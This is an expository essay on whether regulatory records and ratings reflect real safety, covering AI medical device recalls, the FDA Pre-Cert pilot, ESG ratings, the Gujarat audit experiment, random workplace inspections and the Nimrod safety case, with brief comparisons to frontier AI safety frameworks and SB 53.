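Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States are software that helps doctors read scans, and nearly all have come through the 510(k) route. Manufacturers could get many of them cleared without testing them on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices with FDA recall records in November 2024. They classified each device by whether its public FDA summary reported a clinical test using existing patient data, a test that followed new patients, or no clinical test.

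Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices generally. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020.

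Devices made by companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of being recalled. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing them to launch early. Listed companies probably also sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault, and they may make more of the scanners and other machines in which hardware can fail as well as software. The higher recall rate is therefore not clear evidence that large companies use their regulatory departments to get weak products cleared.

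In a follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI-enabled devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, which suggests that hardware is important. The rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study, 7.2% for those with no information about one, and 2.6% for those with a study.

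After Ren and colleagues adjusted for device type and other differences, the threefold gap between devices with and without a clinical study became much smaller. For a typical device with no safety warnings, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. The plausible ranges, 1.2 to 12.7% and 1.6 to 16.8%, overlap almost completely. Clinical testing may well prevent recalls, but 43 recalled devices are too few to show by how much. *PROACTIVE-AI*, another 2026 study, found that the number of patients in a device's trials was the best predictor of recalls, but it used Lee and colleagues' data, so it adds little independent support.

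Both recall studies relied on public summaries, so "no validation" means that the manufacturer reported none. Devices with fuller records had fewer recalls, which is evidence that these records track safety to some degree. But manufacturers could get clearance without a clinical study, so they had little reason to run a poor one just to complete the file. If the FDA began to reward any study at all, some manufacturers would probably run the cheapest one that qualified, and the link between records and safety would weaken, as Frankel and Kartik's model predicts.

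Very few studies measure what happens to patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials measured results such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied on links in FDA summaries, so it may have missed some trials, but probably too few to change the conclusion. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that trials are scarce partly because a young company gains little financially from running one. Investors reward the company for getting clearance, and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not the devices help patients.

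### Approving the firm instead of the product

Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA piloted a different approach for software, called Precertification (Pre-Cert). The pilot explored whether officials could assess a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence" once and then review its individual products more lightly. Frontier AI safety frameworks rely on a similar assumption that well-run organisations will make safe models.

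FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) is the final report on a pilot with nine companies. Officials met engineers, security staff and managers, and looked at how each company developed and maintained its software. They learned more from data on how well those processes worked over time than from the written procedures. Useful measures included complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version). The officials identified 250 possible measures and sorted the common ones into nine categories, even though the companies developed software in different ways. They found it harder to build a consistent, repeatable method from the information that the companies volunteered.

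The first appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support decisions about products. Officials then tried replacing part of a product's file with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report. A general summary, however impressive its account of the company's culture, was less useful than either because it raised more questions than it answered.

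The FDA also concluded that an appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A good company can still make a bad product, especially when it tries something new.

Legal limits ended the pilot. The FDA couldn't require participants to provide more information than existing law demanded. It could test the approach only on new types of device, and any special rules it set for one of these would also have applied to later equivalents from companies outside the pilot. A federal paperwork law made it difficult to include more than nine companies. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* notes that at least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority. The FDA asked Congress for new powers. The pilot covered too few products to show whether companies with good appraisals went on to make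 safer devices.

### Fraud, weak standards or skill at filing?

A bad device can be approved because the manufacturer lied, because the rules asked for too little evidence, or because a skilled manufacturer made a weak case look strong. Each problem needs a different remedy. Surprise visits and product tests catch lies, but they don't help when a manufacturer honestly submits a file with no clinical trial. Requiring a trial wouldn't have stopped PIP, which could have tested implants filled with good gel and sold ones filled with bad gel.

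Undetected fraud is almost impossible to count, but recall data suggest that fraud isn't the usual cause of recalls. In Mooghali and colleagues' study, the most common reasons were faults in design or in the choice of materials and components (37%) and poor control of manufacturing (19%). The FDA would probably classify some undetected frauds under these headings too, but most design faults can be explained without assuming that the manufacturer was dishonest.

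The evidence best supports weak standards as the explanation. The mesh manufacturers apparently broke no rule by comparing one poorly studied product with another, and a company may lawfully cite a recalled predicate. The link between better trials and fewer serious recalls also fits this explanation, although careful companies may both run better trials and make better products. Researchers could separate these two explanations for the link by studying a rule change that required all manufacturers of one type of device to run trials.

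None of these studies measures how skilled companies are at filing. When a device is cleared and later recalled, the data don't show whether the company filed skilfully for a weak device or simply benefited from a low standard. A researcher could investigate this by comparing similar devices whose manufacturers used regulatory consultants of different quality. If skilful filing were helping weak devices get cleared, devices with better consultants would have more recalls than others with equally strong test results.

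The studies also cover only devices that reached the market, so they leave out safe devices that the FDA rejected because of a poor application, or that a small company abandoned because it could not afford to apply. A system that favoured good filers would approve some unsafe devices and keep some safe ones off the market, but recalls can reveal only the first kind of error.

### The burden on small manufacturers

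In its analysis of the Toulon judgment, CMS predicted that tougher duties for notified bodies would make audits slower and more expensive, and that manufacturers and eventually patients would pay the extra cost. It also expected some notified bodies to merge, leaving too little capacity for the work. Small manufacturers would suffer most, since they have fewer products to spread the cost across and less money to keep them going while they wait.

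The cost depends on the kind of check. In an afternoon, a notified body can compare gel purchases with the number of implants, and the FDA would pay for rotating its own investigators. Neither would burden a small company much, and the PIP case and the inspection study suggest that both could prevent serious harm. A clinical trial is far more expensive. Recall studies can't show whether a trial is worth the money for every device, because they don't measure how many useful products a trial requirement would keep off the market.

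Exempting small companies altogether would be risky, because the number of patients a device can harm depends more on its sales and where it goes in the body than on its manufacturer's size. Requiring trials of every company could also help careful small ones, because a start-up that pays for a trial now competes with others that have the same clearance and have saved the money.

As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA grant some clearances that would lapse after a limited time unless the manufacturer supplied evidence that the device worked. A small company could then earn money from a product while testing it. The first patients would bear more of the risk, so the arrangement suits an implant much less than a program that sorts scans for a radiologist to check.

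## Do ESG ratings reward good conduct or more disclosure?

Most ESG ratings combine what a company promises with what it does, and researchers can examine the two separately. Research on these ratings therefore comes closer to separating conduct from documentation skill than recall data do, because recalls show which devices failed but not which manufacturers were good at filing.

An ESG rating is a score for how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, working conditions and the independence of its board. Private agencies sell these ratings to investors. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, trace the first ones to the 1980s and count 709 indicators behind six well-known ratings. Sustainalytics, one of the six agencies, scores companies on dozens of criteria and adds up the weighted scores. One criterion covers environmental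 fines, and another covers programmes and targets for using more renewable energy. A company can do well on the second before its energy use has changed.

A company can operate with a poor rating, but ratings affect which companies grow. If many investors prefer shares in highly rated companies, those companies can raise money more cheaply. By 2020, according to Berg and colleagues, 3,038 investors with over $100 trillion in assets had signed a commitment to take ESG information into account. In experiments described by SMU Cox, an American business school, participants divided $5,000 among three stocks, and a simple climate rating raised climate-friendly investment by $292, or 20%. *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors* (Dumitrescu, 2025) reports that individual investors reacted strongly to upgrades that came only from a change in the agency's method, while institutions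 seemed indifferent.

### What ESG funds hold

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, studied 147 self-described ESG mutual funds in America between 2010 and 2018. They compared these with 2,428 other funds that the same 74 managers ran in the same years. They measured conduct by federal penalties and carbon emissions instead of ratings.

| Companies that, in a given year, had | Average share of a fund's holdings | Difference for ESG funds |
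|---|---|---|
| Any federal violation | 50.5% | +2.6 points |
| A labour violation | 36.9% | +3.8 points |
| An environmental violation | 15.1% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| A consumer protection violation | 13.1% | −2.3 points |
| Disclosed their direct carbon emissions | 62.6% | +9.3 points |

The biggest difference was in disclosure. ESG funds held more companies that published their direct emissions, but those companies did not clearly emit less per dollar of revenue. Their indirect emissions, from sources such as suppliers and transport, were about 14% higher per dollar. Many of the emissions figures were estimates because only about a fifth of the North American companies in the database published their own.

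ESG funds did hold companies with higher ESG scores. Raghunandan and Rajgopal therefore looked at what made a company's score change over time, using two common ratings, KLD and Asset4. Scores rose when a company published more ESG information or began disclosing its direct emissions, but did not fall when federal agencies fined it or when its emissions per dollar of revenue went up. Fund managers seem to have relied on scores that depended on disclosure, and were probably not looking for companies with bad records.

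One defence of the ratings is that they are meant to measure risk rather than conduct. MSCI, another agency, says that its ratings measure a company's resilience to ESG risks, and a heavy polluter may be well prepared for new pollution rules. But many ESG funds don't present ESG to their customers as a matter of financial risk. Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest funds and found that 22 gave ESG issues as reasons to choose or avoid a company without mentioning financial consequences.

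A more serious problem is that the comparison does not adjust for the size of the companies a fund holds, although it does adjust for the fund's own size, age, returns and mix of industries. A large company has more sites for inspectors to visit and more staff to write sustainability reports. If ESG funds favour large companies, they will hold more companies with at least one violation, even if those companies treat each worker as well as smaller ones do. Measuring emissions per dollar of revenue largely avoids this problem, and on that measure ESG funds did worse only for indirect emissions. The study therefore supports the claim that ESG funds failed to choose better companies more strongly than the claim that they chose worse ones.

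Funds did better when their label depended on measured emissions. Morningstar, an investment research company, gives a "Low Carbon" designation based partly on the emissions of the companies in a fund. ESG funds with this designation held companies whose direct emissions per dollar of revenue were about a fifth below the average, though the estimate is imprecise. Morningstar introduced the designation only in 2018 and based it partly on earlier emissions, so some of the difference reflects how it selected the funds. These funds were no better than others on environmental violations, which the designation does not cover.

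### Do companies keep the promises that ratings reward?

A rating based on promises could still be useful if companies kept them. Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, tested this on 7,232 listed companies from 2003 to 2020. They sorted 169 measures into promises (reports, policies, activities and targets) and results (such as emissions, accidents and scandals). They then compared each company with others in its industry, and counted one as beating another only if it was at least as good on every relevant measure and better on at least one. A company's score was the number of companies it beat minus the number that beat it, so they didn't have to decide how much weight to give injuries relative to carbon emissions.

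A company whose promises were one standard deviation higher had a rating from Refinitiv, a financial data company, that was 0.33 standard deviations higher. A company whose results were one standard deviation better had a rating 0.05 standard deviations lower. Overall, companies that promised more did not go on to achieve better results, even 15 years later. The exceptions were wastewater and, in the most recent years, greenhouse gases, though the effect for greenhouse gases was small.

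Bams and van der Kroft also studied investors who had signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment. These investors owned 4.9 percentage points more of a company that reported on everything than of one that reported on nothing. They owned 1.4 points less of a company with the best results in its industry than of one with the worst. In a simulation, a portfolio of the top-rated tenth of companies in each industry had 40% more emissions than the benchmark, 77% worse labour conditions and more than three times as many controversies.

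On this evidence, responsible investors were selecting worse companies. But a new version of the same paper, *Tilting the wrong firms?* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2026), finds that companies that promise more do go on to improve overall, especially on issues that investors watch closely, such as greenhouse gases. They carry out promises of green investment about three times as fast as promises to cut emissions. The new version covers 9,130 companies and two more years, with more than twice as many annual observations. Ratings and responsible investors still follow promises (now called "aspirations") much more than results. An increase of one standard deviation in aspirations raises responsible investors' holdings by about 4.5%, while better results make no difference.

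Bams and van der Kroft now think that responsible investors are often backing companies at an early stage of improvement. When these investors own more of such a company, its shareholders later accept a return that is lower by 0.27 percentage points for each standard deviation of ownership, so the company can raise money more cheaply. It also tends to patent more technology for limiting climate change. But the investors may just be good at spotting companies that would have improved anyway. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that companies disclosed more about emissions as more ESG funds bought their shares, but did not otherwise behave better. Bams and van der Kroft reply that real improvements take longer to appear.

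The change of conclusion greatly weakens the case that ratings select worse companies, because that case relied on promises being empty. It also shows that the answer depends on the sample and method. Both versions support the narrower finding that ratings are weak evidence of a company's present conduct. In the 2026 version, companies with larger environmental fines had higher aspiration scores, perhaps because they made new commitments in response.

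European evidence still points towards worse selection. *What You See Is Not What You Get*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova of research by Manuel Kathan and colleagues, covers 417 accusations of greenwashing (making a company look greener than it is) against large European companies from 2015 to 2023. Ratings from LSEG (formerly Refinitiv) correlated at 0.57 with companies' claimed environmental performance and at −0.26 with their real performance. Claimed performance rose by about 40% over the period, while real performance hardly changed.

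A correlation of −0.26 is weak and accounts for only about 7% of the variation between companies. Large companies and those with high scores faced the most accusations, but journalists and campaigners watch large companies more closely, and the researchers could count only accusations published online. The studies also share more of their data than they seem to. Asset4, which Raghunandan and Rajgopal used, is an older name for the Refinitiv and LSEG ratings, and both versions of Bams and van der Kroft's paper take their promises and results from the same company's data.

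Together, the findings of these studies resemble the case in Frankel and Kartik's model where records mostly reflect documentation skill. They do not show the extreme case, where choosing at random would work better than relying on the records.

### How companies respond to the scoring

Companies also respond to the details of a scoring system. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks companies to complete a questionnaire about their environmental effects and publishes its scoring method. CDP says scoring gives companies an incentive to measure and manage those effects "through disclosing to CDP". Questions about governance and target-setting typically carry more weight at the higher levels of the score.

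In *The influence of rating methodology on disclosure behavior* (2026), Callery reproduced CDP's scoring to see which answers earned the most points. Companies put more effort into the parts of the questionnaire that were worth more, and changed what they disclosed when CDP changed the value of an answer. On average, companies with higher scores did not have better carbon performance. *Climate change disclosure ratings* (Bui, Chelli and Houqe, 2021) found that, among companies that answered CDP's questionnaire between 2011 and 2015, those with poor ratings improved their disclosure scores but did not reduce their emissions.

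Companies can easily revise their carbon targets as well as announce them. Callery's *Research focus* page summarises his work with Eun-Hee Kim, which found that companies often changed these targets and that their claims to have met them frequently contradicted their own emissions data. Companies that strengthened a target usually also extended the deadline, and their emissions tended to rise afterwards.

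Some companies also use their documentation skills to obscure bad news and protect their ratings. *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency* (Fabrizio and Kim, 2019) found that companies with bad environmental news wrote in a more complicated way, which softened the effect of the news on their ratings.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, found a similar response to Sustainalytics. They followed 300 companies every month from August 2009 to September 2019. When the agency gave a criterion more weight, the average score on that criterion rose from 46.2 to 47.2 out of 100 in the same month. Scores did not drop when a criterion lost weight.

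Few companies could cut their pollution that quickly. But Sustainalytics sends companies a draft of their assessment and asks for comments, so they can send new documents or argue for a higher score. The effect was strongest for criteria about preparedness, many of which a company can meet by writing a policy, for example on money laundering. It was also stronger at companies with more ESG-focused investors or more European sales, which had more to gain from a good rating. Where scores rose with the weights, Cornaggia and Cornaggia found no sign that harmful incidents fell over the next year and almost no sign that toxic releases fell over two years.

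Sustainalytics may instead have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed its weight. Scores did become more volatile at those times, as this explanation predicts. Cornaggia and Cornaggia reply that a new scoring method should lower some scores as well as raise others, whereas the average went up. That argument is less convincing if the new method was more generous. Either way, a one-point rise is too small to explain most of the difference between companies, and it is better evidence of an incentive effect than of a selection effect.

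When Refinitiv changed its scoring, the companies whose scores fell most later recovered by publishing sustainability reports, setting up committees and answering surveys, according to *Do firms care about ESG ratings?* (2024). Some of this may have begun before the change. Companies also differ in how actively they manage their ratings. *Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence* (2026) sorts 13 listed German companies into four types, the first of which is "Passive Receivers". In Frankel and Kartik's model, ratings can favour the wrong firms only if firms differ in this way.

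Ratings can also improve conduct. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* describes a study by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley of toxic emissions at American companies, some of which KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004. Their paper, *Can ratings have indirect effects?*, found that a company's emissions often fell when more of its peers were rated. The effect depended on whether the company itself was rated, whether its rating was good or bad, and often on competition and regulation. Being compared with rivals may have encouraged some companies to pollute less. Bui and colleagues similarly found that publishing a company's emissions intensity had some effect on its emissions, whereas publishing its disclosure rating did not.

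### Could the weak link be noise?

ESG rating agencies disagree widely about the same companies. Berg and colleagues compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies and found correlations between pairs of agencies of 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. A noisy rating would correlate only weakly with conduct even if no company tried to influence it.

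Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement between rating agencies into three parts. Differences in measurement account for 56%. For example, one agency may judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Another 38% comes from covering different subjects, and only 6% from weighting them differently. An agency that scores a company highly in one category also tends to score it highly in others, which explains 15% of the variation in category scores.

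Agencies also differ in which rivals they compare a company with. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) attributes 30% of the differences in ESG scores at industry level to this choice. More disclosure may not help agencies agree, as the title of the American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About* indicates.

Random noise can't explain the whole pattern, because it would weaken a rating's link with disclosure as much as its link with conduct, and the link with disclosure remains strong. If each rating consists of something all the agencies measure plus its own random error, an average correlation of 0.54 between agencies' ratings means that a typical rating has a correlation of about 0.73 with the shared part. That is fairly high, but the shared part could be the amount a company publishes.

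Averaging several ratings can reduce random error, but it doesn't remove a preference for disclosure that the agencies share. The top-rated portfolio in Bams and van der Kroft's 2022 simulation used the average of three agencies' ratings and still had worse results than the benchmark.

ESG agencies earn most of their money from the investors who use their ratings, unlike the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe. Berg and colleagues point out that companies therefore can't shop around for the highest rating. Ratings still followed disclosure even though investors paid for them, so changing who pays an evaluator may not help if the evaluator still depends on documents from the company.

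Being open about scoring methods also has drawbacks. Britain's financial regulator thinks disagreement between rating agencies is not harmful in itself if the agencies explain their methods and data, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG Ratings*. Investors need those explanations to interpret a rating, but Callery's results suggest companies use them to find the points that are easiest to earn.

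### Voluntary ratings and mandatory reporting

Most of these findings come from settings where companies could choose what to publish. CDP's questionnaire was voluntary, and so was most carbon disclosure by American companies in the period Raghunandan and Rajgopal studied. When disclosure is voluntary, publishing anything can set a company apart, and it can also be a sign of good conduct. *Coming Clean* (2011) found that large American companies with better environmental performance disclosed more about climate change, although it measured performance partly with ratings that may have rewarded disclosure.

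If the law requires every company to publish the same figures, a company gains little just by publishing, and results become easier to compare. The link between ratings and the quantity of disclosure may therefore be much weaker under mandatory reporting. Some mandatory disclosure has also changed conduct. Companies' responses to scoring are more likely to persist under mandatory reporting, because companies can still write obscurely, revise their targets and concentrate on whatever earns the most points.

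The 2022 version of Bams and van der Kroft's paper includes one test of mandatory reporting, based on a European directive that required large companies to report on social and environmental matters from 2017. The cost of capital at German and Austrian companies then fell by about one percentage point relative to companies in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. They saw this as a reward for promises, because other researchers had found only weak evidence that measured results improved. But investors may also accept a lower return when they know more about a company, so the fall does not prove that they were rewarding empty promises.

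SB 53 falls between voluntary and mandatory reporting, because large AI developers must publish a framework but choose most of the commitments in it. Some transparency scores already rate AI developers on what they publish. Customers or rating agencies that scored SB 53 frameworks in this way could reward a long list of policies over a short list of well-run tests. They would reduce that risk by scoring results that all companies must measure in the same way, provided someone checked the measurements.

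## When have records tracked or improved real safety?

A company may first think a danger through when it writes about it. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes rules and industry programmes that rely on this effect. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, has plant managers assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell the surrounding community about the risks. It doesn't prescribe equipment or set a permitted level of accidents. SB 53 takes much the same approach to frontier developers.

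Records can also help outsiders. A dated risk assessment helps a court decide what managers knew before an accident, and an inspector can compare a company's purchases with its output, as the Toulon court thought PIP's certifier should have done. Published records can lead investors, customers and neighbours to put pressure on the company. Researchers have to measure injuries or pollution to find out whether any of this makes people safer.

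### Publishing figures that already existed

The Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so the law changed only how many people were likely to see them. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with others whose owners were not registered, and found that safety citations and injuries fell at the mines covered by the law. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries, based on a working version of the study that covered 151 registered owners.

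Labour productivity fell too. This is a drawback of the rule, but it is also evidence that the mines changed how they worked, since better paperwork alone would probably not have slowed mining.

Investors seem to have provided the pressure. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the same research, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an "imminent danger" order from an inspector, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. Registered owners may have been reacting to other pressures in the same years, but the fall in share prices makes it more likely that the disclosures themselves mattered.

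British evidence on carbon emissions is similar. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies then cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, without a significant change in their profit margins. The study used emissions data from plants in the EU's carbon market, where companies already had to have their figures verified, so creative reporting is unlikely to explain the fall.

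This result is better than most for ESG ratings, where companies could often choose what to disclose. Frankel and Kartik warn that a larger audience gives firms more reason to inflate their records. Firms in the mines and the carbon market had little room to do so. Federal inspectors wrote the mines' citations, so a mine couldn't reduce their number through better writing.

### Requiring a plan

SB 53's framework duty has a closer parallel in American state laws that require factories to review their production and write a plan for reducing toxic pollution. Each factory chooses its own goals and methods. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in states with and without such laws. Toxic releases fell further where the law required a plan, at least in the first years.

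This evidence is weakened by the fact that factories report their own toxic releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A factory that studies its production for the first time may find leaks it had never counted, or a way of estimating them that gives lower figures. Planning probably reduced pollution, but the size of the effect is less certain than in the carbon study.

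### Are certified firms safer?

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. To be certified, a company had to adopt set procedures but didn't have to achieve a particular injury rate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined whether certified American workplaces were safer in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* According to BSI, a British standards body that sells certification, the certified workplaces had 20% fewer cases of injury and illness than a matched group of uncertified ones, and the difference held for injuries of every severity.

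Certified firms can have fewer injuries than others because safer firms choose certification, because certification makes firms safer, or both. Suppose certified factories have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have 6. If the certified factories had 5 before they adopted the standard, and the others haven't changed, half the gap comes from selection and half from improvement.

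In the American data, certification seems to have both tracked and improved safety. Bureau Veritas, another company that sells certification, reports that the researchers found safer organisations more likely to seek it. The 20% figure comes from comparing workplaces that were similar beforehand, so it comes closer to measuring improvement. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger at firms with complex operations in which a fault in one part quickly affects the others.

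But companies often seek a certificate just after new managers have decided to take safety seriously, so injuries might have fallen without it. Companies with worse safety can also be more likely to seek certification. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely connected with accident rates, and it was more common in industries with worse accident records.

A customer choosing a supplier benefits whether certification makes firms safer or safer firms are more likely to get certified, because the certified firm is safer either way. A regulator considering compulsory certification can count only on the improvement that certification causes, and firms that had never wanted a certificate might do the minimum to get one.

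### The Gujarat experiment

Companies usually pay the certifiers who check them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when auditors' pay doesn't come from the companies they audit.

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The rules were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years. They could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price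 was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system, and the other 240 carried on as before. In the new system, auditors were assigned at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

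Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when engineers repeated them | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, false readings clustered just below the limit, where a factory attracts little attention. For particles in chimney gases, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, probably because writing down a figure near the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low one. The old system therefore hid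 good performance as well as bad, so a regulator relying on the reports couldn't have rewarded the cleanest factories.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest or more capable auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

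Only the dirtiest factories seem to have cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. Mainly the worst polluters, therefore, risked severe penalties if reports were accurate. As in Burnat and Davidson's model, the new audits raised the chance of usable evidence, and factories responded where the penalty was large.

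The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pay may have mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the regulator's auditors began earning more for accuracy. Rotation can't have been the decisive change, because the old system already limited auditors to three years at a factory.

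Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the state adopted random assignment in 2015. The rules now also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Two years may have been too short to reveal whether auditors and the engineers who check them would eventually start to collude.

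### Random inspections in California

Governments can also use their own inspectors. The benefit of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit the most dangerous workplaces, so a simple comparison would make inspections look harmful. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for a safety inspection. They compared each with a similar workplace that had been eligible but was not picked.

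Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers detected no harm to employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. Employers might have discouraged staff from reporting injuries after an inspection. But minor injuries are easier to hide than serious ones, so if that had been the main response, the number of reported injuries should have fallen by a larger percentage than their total cost. Instead, the average cost per injury fell by almost a fifth. A few very expensive injuries can distort such averages, so this evidence against under-reporting is reassuring but not conclusive.

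The same researchers later studied a federal programme that sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate, as Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes. Their published estimate was again a reduction of about 9%, this time in serious injuries over five years.

These results fit the evidence that factory inspections help predict recalls of medical devices. They are more encouraging than the short-lived improvements at American nursing homes, which can roughly predict when inspectors will come.

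### Safety cases and the Nimrod

In some dangerous industries, companies have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A company might claim that an aircraft is safe to fly, divide this into smaller claims that each known hazard is under control, and support each one with a test result or a design drawing. A good safety case should make gaps in the reasoning easy to see.

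Governments have generally introduced safety cases after disasters. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) gives the example of the rail crash at Clapham Junction in London. It also cites an estimate by Det Norske Veritas, a risk management company, that North Sea oil operators saved more than twice the cost of their safety cases by having fewer accidents. But the estimate compares actual losses with those expected from earlier accident rates, so some of the savings may have come from better equipment or greater caution after a disaster.

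The best-documented failure is the loss of a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing 14 people. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The design had carried this danger for decades. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official UK inquiry and reported its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

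The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before the fire. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work. The project took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry's summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations then failed to stop it:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably caused the fire. It deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from its customer and gave the impression that the job was complete.
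- The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod didn't read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

BAE's conduct resembles proxy compliance, but the ministry's is harder to explain that way. British crews flew the aircraft, so the ministry had good reason to want an honest answer about whether it was safe. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise. The ministry's support organisation had also been ordered to cut its costs by 20% in five years. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, savings were easier to measure than attention to safety.

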